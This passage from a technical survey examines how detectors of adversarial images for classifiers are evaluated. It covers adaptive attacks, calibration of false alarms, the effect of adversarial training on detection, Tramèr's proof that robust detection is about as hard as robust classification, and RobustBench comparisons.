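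One failed attack, even by someone who knows of the detector, does not show that the detector is robust. When Carlini and Wagner first attacked the detector based on randomised runs, it still caught 60% of their adversarial images. They then replaced their objective, which was poorly suited to gradient descent, and succeeded 98% of the time. People who propose a detector have little incentive to keep attacking it after one attempt fails, so independent tests carry more weight.

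Evaluators should report false alarms as well as detections. Suppose one picture in 10,000 is adversarial, and a detector catches 90% of attacks with 1% false alarms, which is a detectability of 94.5%. In a million pictures, it catches 90 of the 100 attacks but also flags 9,999 clean pictures, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Carlini and Wagner recommend stating the detection rate at 1% false alarms.

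The threshold has to come from clean pictures that played no part in training or testing. Yun and colleagues use a simple rule with a guarantee. For $n$ clean scores and a target false alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score with rank

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

counted from the lowest. With 999 scores and a target of 5%, this is the 950th. A new clean picture then exceeds the threshold with a probability of at most 5%, averaged over possible calibration sets, provided that it comes from the same source as the others. Under severe but innocent changes to the pictures, their detector raised too many alarms until they set the threshold again on pictures of the new kind. A system that works outdoors would need that test before anyone relied on it.

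Several checks can show that an attack is weak without needing a stronger one for comparison. An attack's success rate should not fall as its budget grows, and an attacker who knows about the detector should do at least as well as one who doesn't. RADAR's published results fail both checks. Different attacks with the same budget should also give similar results, as they did for the verifier. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also confirmed that every perturbation they counted stayed within its budget and produced the target label, which rules out simple errors that would make an attack look stronger than it is.

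The tests should include attacks and budgets that the developer didn't train on, and data more varied than handwritten digits. Developers should also publish their code. Carlini and Wagner could not get the code for seven of the ten schemes, even after writing to the authors, and had to rebuild those detectors before attacking them.

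## Detecting perturbations aimed at an adversarially trained classifier

Most of the detectors described so far protect an ordinary classifier. Metzen found that a detector could identify singular perturbations that still fool a classifier after adversarial training, and he concluded that these perturbations share patterns. This conclusion may hold only for the attack he used, and adversarial training can make perturbations easier or harder to detect.

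### What detection implies about shared patterns

Detectors are usually trained and tested on perturbations from the same attack algorithm. The pattern these perturbations share may therefore come from how the algorithm chooses among the many perturbations that would fool the classifier.

With FGSM at a budget of 8, for example, nearly every pixel value changes by +8 or −8, so a detector could learn to recognise this two-valued noise. An attacker who shrinks each change to a random size between 6 and 8 removes that pattern, and the picture would often still fool the classifier.

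Li, Wang and Wu (2020), in *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?*, found a real case of this kind. They measured a picture's input sensitivity, the length of the loss gradient for the label that the classifier returns:

$$S(x)=\Big\|\nabla_x L\big(f_\theta(x),\hat y\big)\Big\|_2 .$$

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, attacks that search for perturbations of small Euclidean length produced images with far higher sensitivity than clean ones. Sensitivity did not clearly separate clean images from those produced by attacks that limit the change to each pixel, so detecting these attacks required a second detector that takes the pixels as input.

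With two labels, a short calculation explains the difference. If the returned label leads by $m$ logits, then

$$S(x)=\frac{\|\nabla_x m\|_2}{1+e^{m}} .$$

An attack that searches for the shortest perturbation stops just past the decision boundary, where $m$ might be 0.1 and the gradient of $m$ is multiplied by 0.475. For a clean picture that is classified confidently, with $m=10$, the factor is 0.000045, about 10,000 times smaller. The detector is therefore detecting where the search stopped. An attacker with budget left can continue past the boundary, and attacks with a per-pixel budget usually do.

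In tests, detectors trained on one attack have caught some other attacks and missed others. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* describes a detector trained on FGSM that failed against an attack that changes only a few pixels. *Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection* (2019) reports that a detector based on distances between neighbouring pictures' activations scored 91.2 out of 100 on FGSM, its training attack, but 29.1 on Carlini and Wagner's attack on MNIST. The paper's own detector, trained on an attack with several steps, scored 97.6 on the same test. Because the training attacks differed, the comparison partly reflects the known weakness of training on FGSM. Still, the paper's result with its own detector shows that different gradient-based attacks can leave a common trace.

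Attacks that don't follow the classifier's gradient may leave a different pattern. *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* (2025) reports that perturbations from generative models evade detectors that do well on gradient-based attacks. It also argues that the noise distributions of different attacks lie close together, so a detector trained on suitably varied noise could cover unseen attacks. Even that detector would cover only attacks that people have already designed. Carlini and Wagner concluded from their ten case studies that the properties researchers believed were intrinsic to adversarial examples are not intrinsic. Metzen's conclusion is sound if it refers to the perturbations his attack produced, but his detector's success can't establish that every perturbation that would fool the classifier contains a pattern.

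### Why adversarial training could help a detector

For a given picture, an attacker needs a perturbation large enough to fool the classifier and inconspicuous enough to pass the detector. If $\varepsilon_c$ is the smallest size that fools the classifier and $\varepsilon_d$ is the largest that can pass the detector, no attack on the whole system is possible when $\varepsilon_c>\varepsilon_d$. Adversarial training raises $\varepsilon_c$ for many pictures, so it would help the defender if $\varepsilon_d$ stayed the same.

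Larger perturbations are usually easier to detect. In *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (2025), a master's thesis at Leiden University, Rojas trained ten small networks on clean images to imitate an ordinary classifier's features. The anomaly score measures how much these networks disagree with the classifier. Rojas attacked the classifier with FGSM, keeping each perturbation's direction fixed while raising the budget from 1/255 to about 100/255, and the score rose quickly. On MNIST and SVHN, the score passed the alarm threshold before the classifier's accuracy had fallen much. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it passed the threshold only between 8/255 and 16/255, when the classifier was already making more errors.

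The detection score depends on the classifier's features, which adversarial training changes, so the same thresholds may not apply to a robust CIFAR-10 classifier. If they did, many attacks would have to be large enough to trigger the detector. Detection also doesn't always improve with perturbation size. In the same thesis, a detector built from a generative model did best on small perturbations and got worse as they grew.

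The argument also depends on how the attack sets the perturbation's size. An attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation needs a larger one against a robust classifier. PGD with a fixed budget typically uses most of that budget against both standard and robust classifiers, so its perturbations don't get larger. They succeed less often against the robust classifier, and any change in detectability must come from their pattern.

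An attacker who knows of the detector must also evade it, which can conflict with fooling the classifier. On 1,000 successful attacks, Yun and colleagues compared the gradient that raises the classifier's loss with the one that lowers part of their detector's score. The median cosine between the two was −0.76, where −1 means exactly opposite, and it was negative for 99.8% of the pictures. A step that helps to fool the classifier therefore tends to raise that part of the detector's score. If the classifier is harder to fool, the attacker has less of the perturbation budget left to bring the score back down.

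These conflicts don't guarantee safety. Rojas also ran PGD against the classifier and detector together, with a perturbation limit of 0.1 (about 25/255). On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the attack had a very high success rate against every detector tested. On SVHN, it succeeded about 20% of the time against Rojas's detector and almost always against the others. All of these tests used ordinary classifiers.

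### Why it could make detection harder

Adversarially trained classifiers are less confident on clean pictures, as the earlier comparison of calibration showed. That would weaken tests that look for low confidence or high sensitivity. In the two-label formula, a robust classifier might give a clean picture a lead of 2 (88% confidence) instead of 10. The clean picture's factor is then 0.119, so a picture just past the boundary is only four times as sensitive as the clean one, compared with 10,000 times for a lead of 10, assuming the gradient of $m$ has the same length at both pictures.

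A second difficulty is that perturbations against robust classifiers look more like the target class. Many detectors measure how far a picture's hidden activations $h(x)$ lie from those of normal pictures with the same predicted label $k$. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d_k(x)^2=\big(h(x)-\mu_k\big)^{\!\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(h(x)-\mu_k\big),$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average activation for that label and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of activations within the classes. It gives most weight to directions in which normal pictures hardly vary. If an attack on an ordinary classifier turns a bird into a "ship" through a faint pattern that few ship pictures contain, the distance may be large. Against a robust classifier, the attack has to add something that resembles a hull, which moves the activations towards the centre of the ship class and makes the distance smaller.

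Rojas raises the same possibility for detectors that model only the classifier's features, but leaves the question open. *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023) gives some indirect evidence against that possibility. It compared detectors on ordinary networks and on networks trained with an added regulariser, with new attacks made for each version of the network. The regulariser greatly improved the Mahalanobis detector. However, this training was not adversarial, so the result doesn't show what happens when perturbations acquire the features of the target class.

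### A comparison on two datasets

Cennamo, Freeman and Kummert (2019), in *A Statistical Defense Approach for Detecting Adversarial Examples*, tested two detectors with and without adversarial training of the classifier. Their own detector works as follows:

1. Make distorted copies of the picture, here one with a median filter, which smooths it, and one with fewer brightness levels.
2. Run the classifier on each copy and join the resulting probabilities into one long vector, the signature $\gamma(x)$.
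3. Look up the average signature $\mu_k$ of the training pictures whose class is the label that the classifier gave the undistorted picture.
4. Compute the cosine between the two vectors,

$$\frac{\gamma(x)\cdot\mu_k}{\|\gamma(x)\|_2\,\|\mu_k\|_2},$$

and flag the picture if it is low.

A clean stop sign keeps its label after smoothing, so its signature points in nearly the same direction as the average for stop signs. If smoothing changes an attacked picture's label, the picture's signature points in a different direction. The other detector, feature squeezing, uses the same distortions but compares the classifier's output on each distorted copy directly with its output on the original.

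The group adversarially trained the finished classifier for a few more epochs, replacing half of each batch with FGSM images at a budget of 0.04, or about 10/255. They then recomputed all test attacks on the new classifier. The table gives the AUC on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs.

| Data | Attack | Feature squeezing: ordinary / adversarially trained classifier | Cennamo and colleagues: ordinary / adversarially trained classifier |
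|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini and Wagner | 0.823 / 0.814 | 0.966 / 0.967 |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 0.822 / 0.807 | 0.970 / 0.967 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM, 0.01 | 0.889 / 0.798 | 0.842 / 0.865 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM, 0.04 | 0.749 / 0.725 | 0.675 / 0.784 |
| GTSRB | Carlini and Wagner | 0.966 / 0.884 | 0.998 / 0.933 |
| GTSRB | DeepFool | 0.962 / 0.886 | 0.996 / 0.933 |
| GTSRB | FGSM, 0.01 | 0.937 / 0.922 | 0.925 / 0.958 |
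| GTSRB | FGSM, 0.04 | 0.736 / 0.895 | 0.741 / 0.928 |

Adversarial training improved the detector proposed by Cennamo and colleagues against FGSM on both datasets. But the AUC fell in ten of the sixteen comparisons, and on the traffic signs both detectors became clearly worse against the two attacks designed to find small perturbations. Cennamo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that adversarial training helps detection, especially of FGSM.

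The group attributes the poorer results to the classifier's slight loss of accuracy. This explanation is weak, because accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points on the traffic signs, where detection got worse, but by 3.3 points on CIFAR-10, where the detector's results against those two attacks hardly changed.

Lower confidence could be part of the reason. The ordinary traffic-sign classifier was on average 97% confident on clean pictures but only about 50% confident on pictures from these two attacks, a gap that adversarial training may have narrowed. But the detector doesn't depend on this gap alone. Tuning Carlini and Wagner's attack for higher confidence on CIFAR-10 raised average confidence from 45% to 64% but lowered the detector's AUC only from 0.966 to 0.953.

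The traffic-sign results also fit poorly with Metzen's finding that blur undoes perturbations more easily after adversarial training. Both detectors rely on a smoothing filter to change the classifier's output on attacked images, so more fragile perturbations should have been easier to detect. The results don't directly contradict each other, because Carlini and Wagner's attack and DeepFool stop close to the decision boundary and so produce fragile perturbations against any classifier.

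The experiment is weak evidence about modern adversarial training. The training used a single-step attack for a few epochs, and FGSM with the same perturbation budget as in training still reduced accuracy to 28% on CIFAR-10 and 32% on the traffic signs. The attacks also targeted only the classifier, so the table applies to an attacker who doesn't know that a detector exists.

### Newer comparisons with stronger training

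A later comparison trained against PGD and found a much larger benefit. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, flag pictures that lie too close to the decision boundary. Write $q(x)$ for the margin, the lead of the top label over the runner-up. Before a successful attack, the correct label leads by $q(x)$, and afterwards a wrong label leads by $q(x+\delta)$. The gap between labels must have moved by at least the sum of the two. If $L$ limits how fast the classifier's output can change and $c$ is a constant, then

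$$q(x+\delta)+q(x)\le c\,L\,\|\delta\|_2\le c\,L\,\varepsilon .$$

Since $q(x)$ is never negative, every successful attack within the budget leaves a margin of at most $cL\varepsilon$. A detector that flags every image with a margin at or below this bound catches all such attacks, but it also flags any clean images in that range. For standard networks, nobody can compute a useful value of $L$ that holds everywhere, so the detector estimates a local value by attacking each input again.

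On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a Euclidean budget of 0.5, one version of the detector caught every attack but also flagged 93.6% of clean pictures. After the network was PGD-trained with the same budget, the detector flagged 32.2% of clean pictures and still caught at least 99% of PGD attacks. On an equal mix of clean and attacked pictures, detectability therefore rose from about 53% to at least 83%. The budget is small, equivalent to an average change of about 2.3 per pixel value on a 0 to 255 scale.

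Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to larger margins on clean pictures. This is compatible with the lower confidence of robust classifiers because the detector depends on the margin relative to the classifier's sensitivity. With $c=1$ and a budget of 0.5, an ordinary classifier with a margin of 10 and a sensitivity of 40 has a threshold of 20, so a clean picture triggers a false alarm. A robust classifier with a margin of 4 and a sensitivity of 5 has a threshold of 2.5, so the picture passes.

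The before-and-after comparison used ordinary PGD. In a separate test on standard networks, the attacker knew about the detector, and at most 2.8% of attempts both fooled the classifier and evaded the detector. That attack maximized the wrong label's margin but didn't try to lower the detector's estimate of $L$, which would also lower the threshold. An attack that targets both the margin and the estimate on the adversarially trained network would be a better test.

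Yun and colleagues did test an informed attacker on both kinds of classifier, using a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. They attacked the classifier's loss and the full detector score together. The table again shows robust accuracy for the classifier and detector together, with a threshold that allowed 25% false alarms. The ranges cover three weights on the detector's score.

| Detector | Ordinary classifier (%) | Adversarially trained classifier (%) |
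|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | 44.5 to 54.3 | 94.0 to 95.4 |
| BEYOND | 19.5 | 93.2 |
| Mao and colleagues | 19.0 | 75.1 |

At a 5% false alarm rate, the score for the paper's own detector rose from just over 20% to just over 93%. Much of this gain comes from the classifier resisting the attack, which doesn't show that the perturbations are easier to detect.

A rough calculation can separate the two contributions. The robust CIFAR-10 models in the filter study correctly classified 86.9% of clean pictures and 56.7% of attacked ones, so attacks succeeded on about 35% of the pictures they had classified correctly. If the classifier here was similar, and attacks got through on 6.5% of pictures, the detector caught roughly four in five of the attacks that fooled the classifier. On the ordinary classifier, where nearly every attack succeeds, the detector caught only about one in five.

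The estimate suggests that adversarial training can make informed attacks easier to detect, but the attack may have been too weak. At a 25% false alarm rate, the attack did the most damage to both classifiers when it gave the detector's score the highest weight tested, so an even higher weight might have done more. A direct comparison would report the detection rate among attacks that fool each classifier.

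A system can also use adversarial training without changing its main classifier. *Adversarial Detector with Robust Classifier* (2022) compares the outputs of an ordinary classifier and a robust one. The detector did better than an earlier method against every attack tested except FGSM, which was too weak to make the two outputs differ clearly.

### Detectors made for universal perturbations

A universal perturbation should be easier to learn because it is the same in every attacked picture. Suppose a pixel value varies across pictures with a standard deviation of 60, on a scale of 0 to 255, and a perturbation changes it by 8. The average of 1,000 attacked pictures minus the average of 1,000 clean ones has a random error of about 2.7 per pixel value, so the perturbation stands out. If each picture has its own perturbation with random signs, the changes average to about 0.25, which is too small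 to distinguish from the error.

A defender who has estimated the perturbation $v$ can check a new image $x$ for it by computing $x\cdot v/\|v\|_2$. Adding $v$ raises this value by $\|v\|_2$, which is about 443 when each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image changes by 8. The many small changes add up, while unrelated variation in the image mostly cancels. It cancels less completely in real images because their pixels are correlated, but a detector can learn to filter out some of that variation first.

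Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2018), in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, place a rectifying network in front of a frozen classifier and train it to alter perturbed images so that the classifier gives them the same labels as the clean versions. A separate detector examines the difference between the rectifying network's input and output, expressed as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns. If it detects a perturbation, the classifier receives the rectified image; otherwise it receives the original. The defence had a success rate of up to 97.5% on perturbations that were not in its training set.

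Those perturbations came from attacks on the undefended classifier, so the result assumes an attacker who doesn't know of the defence. An informed attacker could optimise a new perturbation against the rectifying network, the detector and the classifier together. Hayes and Danezis's retraining rounds showed that training on many known perturbations gives little assurance against this. A detector based on the low-entropy signal in deep layers would have the same weakness, since Sun and colleagues' entropy-aware attack avoided producing that signal.

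Adversarial training already protects a classifier against most small universal perturbations, so a detector of this kind would add less protection to a robust classifier than to an ordinary one. The universal perturbations that still fool robust classifiers are larger and contain shapes that people can recognise, which should make them easier to detect. But no one appears to have published a test of how well they can be detected when the attacker knows about the detector.

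## Why robust detection is about as hard as robust classification

Most of the detectors described so far failed once an attacker knew of them. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gave a general reason to expect this. It proved that anyone with a detector that withstands all perturbations up to some size can build a classifier that withstands all perturbations up to half that size. The classifier would be far too slow to use. But robust classifiers have improved only slowly over many years, so a claim to have built a very robust detector deserves as much suspicion as a claim to have built a very robust classifier.

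### The theorem and its proof

The theorem treats the classifier and the detector as a single system $f$ with a reject option. For any picture, $f$ returns either a label or the symbol $\bot$, which means "rejected". The system is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ on a picture $x$ with the correct label $y$ if

$$f(x)=y\qquad\text{and}\qquad f(\hat x)\in\{y,\bot\}\ \text{ for every }\hat x\text{ with }d(x,\hat x)\le\varepsilon .$$

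The first condition excludes a system that rejects everything, because a false alarm on a clean picture counts as an error, just like a wrong label. Robust accuracy with detection is the share of pictures that meet both conditions.

From such a system, Tramèr builds a classifier that always gives a label. It handles an incoming picture $\hat x$ as follows:

1. Run $f$ on $\hat x$. If $f$ returns a label, return that label.
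2. If $f$ rejects $\hat x$, search all pictures within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that $f$ accepts, call it $x'$, and return $f(x')$.
3. If there is no such picture, return a random label.

At distance $\varepsilon/2$, this classifier is correct on every picture on which $f$ was robust at distance $\varepsilon$. To see why, take such a picture $x$ and let an attacker move it to $\hat x$, with $d(x,\hat x)\le\varepsilon/2$. If $f$ accepts $\hat x$, it returns $y$, because $\hat x$ is well within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. If $f$ rejects $\hat x$, the search is bound to find something, since $x$ itself lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and $f$ accepts it. The search may find a different picture $x'$, but the triangle inequality gives

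$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon,$$

and within that distance $f$ never returns a wrong label. The classifier's clean accuracy is at least as high as that of $f$, because it copies every label that $f$ gives.

The earlier toy case, with inputs of $+1$ and $-1$, illustrates the factor of two. Let $f$ return "positive" above 0.9 and "negative" below $-0.9$, and reject everything in between. An attacker who can shift an input by 1.9 moves $+1$ only to $-0.9$, which $f$ still rejects, so $f$ is robust at distance 1.9. The classifier built from it has to withstand shifts of 0.95. If the attacker moves $+1$ to 0.05, the classifier searches between $-0.9$ and 1.0, finds accepted values only above 0.9, and correctly returns "positive". The classifier tolerates half the shift because it has to divide the distance of 2 between the inputs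 among both classes, while a detector can use nearly all of it.

Error-correcting codes work in the same way. Suppose a sender transmits every bit three times, so that the only valid words are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect any one or two flipped bits, because the result, such as 010, is not a valid word. To recover the message, the receiver picks the nearest valid word, which is correct only if a single bit flipped. In general, a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. Clean pictures correspond to valid words, and perturbations to transmission errors.

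Conversely, given a classifier robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$, one can build a system with a reject option that is robust at distance $\varepsilon$. The system searches within $\varepsilon/2$ of the incoming picture for any point that the classifier labels differently, and rejects the picture if it finds one. A picture $x$ on which the classifier is robust passes this test. If an attacker moves $x$ by up to $\varepsilon$ and the system still accepts the result, the classifier gives the same label everywhere within $\varepsilon/2$ of the attacked picture. That region includes the midpoint between the attacked picture and $x$, where the robust classifier returns the correct label, so the accepted label is also correct. This step needs a midpoint, which exists for the usual measures of distance between pictures but not for all measures.

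Converting a detector into a classifier preserves clean accuracy, but converting a classifier into a detector lowers it to the classifier's robust accuracy, because the new system also rejects clean images near a decision boundary.

Known limits on classifiers carry over to detectors. In some tasks, for example, no classifier can combine high clean accuracy with high robust accuracy at distance $\varepsilon$. By the theorem, no detector can then combine them at distance $2\varepsilon$. (Tramèr's paper gives this distance as $\varepsilon/2$, which seems to be a slip, since a detector at $\varepsilon/2$ yields a classifier only at $\varepsilon/4$.)

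### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims made for 14 detectors. Miller and colleagues (2019), for example, claimed that their CIFAR-10 detector had a robust accuracy with detection of at least 75% for perturbations of Euclidean length up to 2.9, with pixel values between 0 and 1. That length is an average change of about 13 per pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255. If the claim were true, the theorem would give a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a length of 1.45, where the best adversarially trained classifier at the time reached 30%. Either the detector implied a large, unreported advance in robust classification, or it was much weaker than its tests suggested.

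Few papers on detectors report robust accuracy with detection, so Tramèr often had to estimate it. If $e$ is the classifier's error rate on clean pictures, then

$$\text{robust accuracy with detection}\;\ge\;1-\text{false alarm rate}-\text{miss rate}-e .$$

A CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues (2021) had a 20% false alarm rate and missed 19% of informed attacks of length up to 4, and its classifier had a 5% error rate. Together, these rates imply a robust accuracy of at least 56% at a length of 2, where the best classifier reached 10%. The implied accuracy may be higher, since one picture can count towards two of the three error rates.

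The same group also claimed a robust detector on MNIST for perturbations of length up to 8.9, which is much more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest picture of a different digit. An attacker allowed perturbations that large can often replace a 3 with a genuine picture of another digit, which no detector should flag.

The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier much more robust than the best available, mainly because most developers had tested only against fixed attacks that weren't designed to fool the detector. Others had tried attacks designed to fool it, but these were too weak. Carlini and Wagner, and later Tramèr and other colleagues, broke many of these detectors.

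Passing the check is no evidence that a detector works. The odds test, one of the two exceptions, adds noise and measures how the scores change. It claimed at least 66% at 8/255, which was below the 79% that a classifier reached at 4/255, so the theorem gave no reason to doubt the claim. But the attack by Hosseini and colleagues had already reduced the test's detection rate to at most 2.2%.

### The same comparison with today's classifiers

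Classifiers have improved since 2022, so some of the claims might now look less extreme. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust classifiers. It measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack and records a lower figure when somebody finds a stronger attack on a particular model.

The highest robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 73.71%, achieved by a large network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. Its clean accuracy is 93.68%. The best entry from March 2021 had 66.56%, and a 2018 network from one of the papers that established adversarial training with PGD has 44.04%. The best CIFAR-10 figure for perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.5 is 84.97%. The ranking has hardly changed recently. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the network with 73.71% first at 8/255, and Bunzel (2026) found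 in *VanillaBench* that the newest listed model dates from 2024.

The standard attack, AutoAttack, can overestimate robustness even for classifiers. MeanSparse, which modifies an adversarially trained network after training, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255. An attack adapted to the modification reduced this to 73.10%, below the score of the unmodified network. Bunzel ranks MeanSparse first because the ranking uses only AutoAttack.

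RobustBench doesn't measure accuracy at most of the distances the theorem requires, but robust accuracy can't rise as the distance grows, so the best score at one distance limits what is possible at others. The table applies this to nine of the claims, which it lists under their developers' names unless the detector has appeared above. On ImageNet, it uses the 62.12% at 4/255 that Bunzel gives for MeanSparse. Distances are changes per pixel value unless marked as lengths.

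| Detector | Data and distance | Claimed accuracy, at least (%) | Classifier at half the distance, 2022 (%) | Best listed classifier at half the distance, 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10, length 1.7 | 90 | 66 | at most 85.0 |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, length 2.9 | 75 | 30 | at most 85.0 |
| Ma and Liu | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 96 | 85 | at most 95.2 |
| Odds test | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 66 | 79 | at least 73.7 |
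| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 20/255 | 81 | 59 | at most 73.7 |
| Li and colleagues (2019) | CIFAR-10, 26/255 | 80 | 44 | at most 73.7 |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, 10/255 | 76 | 30 | at most 62.1 |
| Ma and Liu | ImageNet, 2/255 | 68 | 55 | at least 62.1 |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet, 2/255 | 30 | 55 | at least 62.1 |

Five of the claims are still higher than any result on the ranking. The 96% claim also exceeds 95.23%, the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model listed at 8/255. On ImageNet, the claim by Ma and Liu is no longer unusual. The best network has 78.80% accuracy on clean images and 62.12% at 4/255, so it may well exceed 68% at 1/255.

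The limit in the table is too loose to settle the claim by Miller and colleagues, but a rough extrapolation is possible. RobustBench lists 80.42% robust accuracy at a perturbation length of 0.5 for the type of network that Tramèr used for comparison. In his tests, it had 66% at 0.85, 36% at 1.35 and 30% at 1.45. The current leader is 4.55 points better at 0.5. Between 0.5 and 0.85, the older network lost about 4 points per 0.1, so the newer one withstands perturbations about 0.1 longer. Near 1.45, the older network lost about 6 points per 0.1, which suggests about 36% for the newer one if it keeps that advantage. The detector would still need to be about twice as good as the best classifier.

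### Certified detectors

All these comparisons depend on attacks, which may be too weak. Certified systems avoid the problem because their robust accuracy is a mathematical guarantee. To certify a system with a reject option, a calculation has to show that no wrong label can win anywhere within the budget. If $z_j$ is the score of label $j$ and $z_\bot$ the score for rejection, it is enough that

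$$\max\big(z_y,\,z_\bot\big)>z_j\qquad\text{for every wrong label }j$$

at every point within the budget, and that the system labels the clean picture correctly. This is a weaker demand than certifying a plain classifier, for which $z_y$ alone has to be the highest.

Tramèr compared a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021) with the best certified classifier he considered on CIFAR-10. The detector had 37% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255, and the classifier had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255. By the converse of the theorem, that classifier yields a slow detector with 39% at 8/255. At twice these distances, the detector had 32% at 16/255 and the classifier had 33% at 8/255.

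This striking agreement rests on only two methods and two budgets. Tramèr also points out that the theorem means less for certified systems. In principle, one could certify any robust classifier by checking every point within the budget, so a slow certified classifier would be no surprise. The certified detector's practical advantage is its speed.

Certification also still greatly reduces clean accuracy. RobustBench includes one certified CIFAR-10 network with a guaranteed accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 32.64%, so the guarantee is nearly exact, but the network classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly.

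### Limits of the theorem

The classifier in the theorem is slow because it has to search for an accepted picture near each rejected one. For a neural network, nobody knows an efficient way to find such a picture or prove that none exists. A developer could approximate the search with gradient steps, but would lose the guarantee. So a detector could in principle be as good as its developers claim without giving anyone a usable robust classifier.

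How much this matters depends on whether extra computation helps make a classifier robust. Tramèr argues that data is the scarcer resource. Earlier work proved that, in an artificial task with Gaussian classes, robust classification needs more training examples than ordinary classification, however much computation is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty is making the classifier robust on new ones. The theorem's classifier uses only the detector's training data, so if it were much better than the best existing classifiers, the improvement would have to come from computation alone.

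Later results weaken this argument a little. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang et al., 2023) raised the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 by 4.58 percentage points, using images from a generative model and no external datasets. Computation partly replaced new data, but it did so during training, whereas the theorem's classifier does all its additional computation when it labels an image. RobustBench can't show whether computation at that stage helps, because it excludes defences that run an optimisation loop, on the grounds that they often just make attacks harder to compute.

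The factor of two also means that detectors can be useful, though they can't solve the problem. The older CIFAR-10 classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 79% robust accuracy at 4/255, and RobustBench lists 64.20% at 8/255 for the same type of network. By the converse, the older classifier can be turned into a detector with 79% robust accuracy at 8/255. A reject option could therefore add up to 15 points at 8/255, the usual budget, but clean accuracy would fall from about 89% to 79% and the system would be slow.

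The proof needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so it doesn't apply to adversarial patches, whose size is the number of adjacent pixels they cover. If an attacker puts a small patch in one corner and the search then changes a small patch in the opposite corner, the smallest single patch that covers both is the whole picture. A detector that is robust to patches therefore may not yield a classifier that is robust to smaller ones.

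The proof does not cover universal perturbations, for a similar reason. The attacker adds the same $v$ to every picture, but the search then makes a further change that depends on the picture, so the sum is no longer universal. A detector that withstands only universal perturbations might therefore be much easier to build than the theorem suggests for detectors in general. The theorem does apply to Metzen's claim about singular perturbations. If his detector caught every perturbation within some budget that fools the classifier, with few false alarms, it would imply a highly robust classifier at half that budget.

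### Training a classifier to reject

Many detectors are added to a finished classifier, but a model can also learn from the start when to reject an input, and its confidence is an obvious signal to use. Ordinary adversarial training helps little with this because it trains the model to label attacked pictures as confidently as clean ones. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019), Stutz and colleagues instead train the model to have low confidence on attacked pictures, and the system rejects any picture whose confidence is below a threshold.

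For a task with $K$ labels, the training target for an attacked picture is a mixture of the correct answer and complete uncertainty,

$$t=\lambda\,e_y+(1-\lambda)\,\tfrac1K\,(1,\dots,1),$$

where $e_y$ gives the correct label a probability of 1. The weight $\lambda$ is 1 for a clean picture and falls to 0 as the perturbation reaches the full budget. With ten labels and $\lambda=0.3$, the target gives the correct label a probability of 37% and each of the others 7%. At the edge of the budget, every label gets 10%.

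This has two advantages over the usual objective. The model doesn't have to find the right label for a badly distorted picture, so it can fit the clean ones more freely, and Stutz and colleagues report better clean accuracy than with ordinary adversarial training. The model's confidence also tends to stay low beyond the training budget. They trained only on changes limited per pixel value, but the model became more robust to larger changes of that kind, to perturbations limited in other ways, such as by Euclidean length, and to attacks on the frame around a picture.

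An attacker who knows of the threshold must find a perturbation that makes the model confident in a wrong label. Most standard attacks don't aim for this, so they would make the method look better than it is. The group therefore adapted seven attacks to maximise confidence directly, ran them for up to 5,000 steps from up to 50 random starting points, and counted the method as failing on an image if any attack succeeded. This effort is necessary, and an independent test would be valuable, because a model that gives almost equal probabilities to all labels around an image leaves the attacker hardly any gradient to follow.

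*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang et al., 2021) combines confidence with a second measure. Suppose the model gives its returned label a probability $p>\tfrac12$, and let $r$ be the probability it gives the correct label. If the returned label is correct, then $r=p>\tfrac12$. If it is wrong, then $r\le1-p<\tfrac12$, because the probabilities sum to one. A system that rejected a picture whenever $p$ or $r$ was at most one half would therefore never return a wrong label. For instance, if the model calls an attacked cat a dog with 70% probability, then $r\le0.3$, while a real dog with the same confidence has $r=0.7$.

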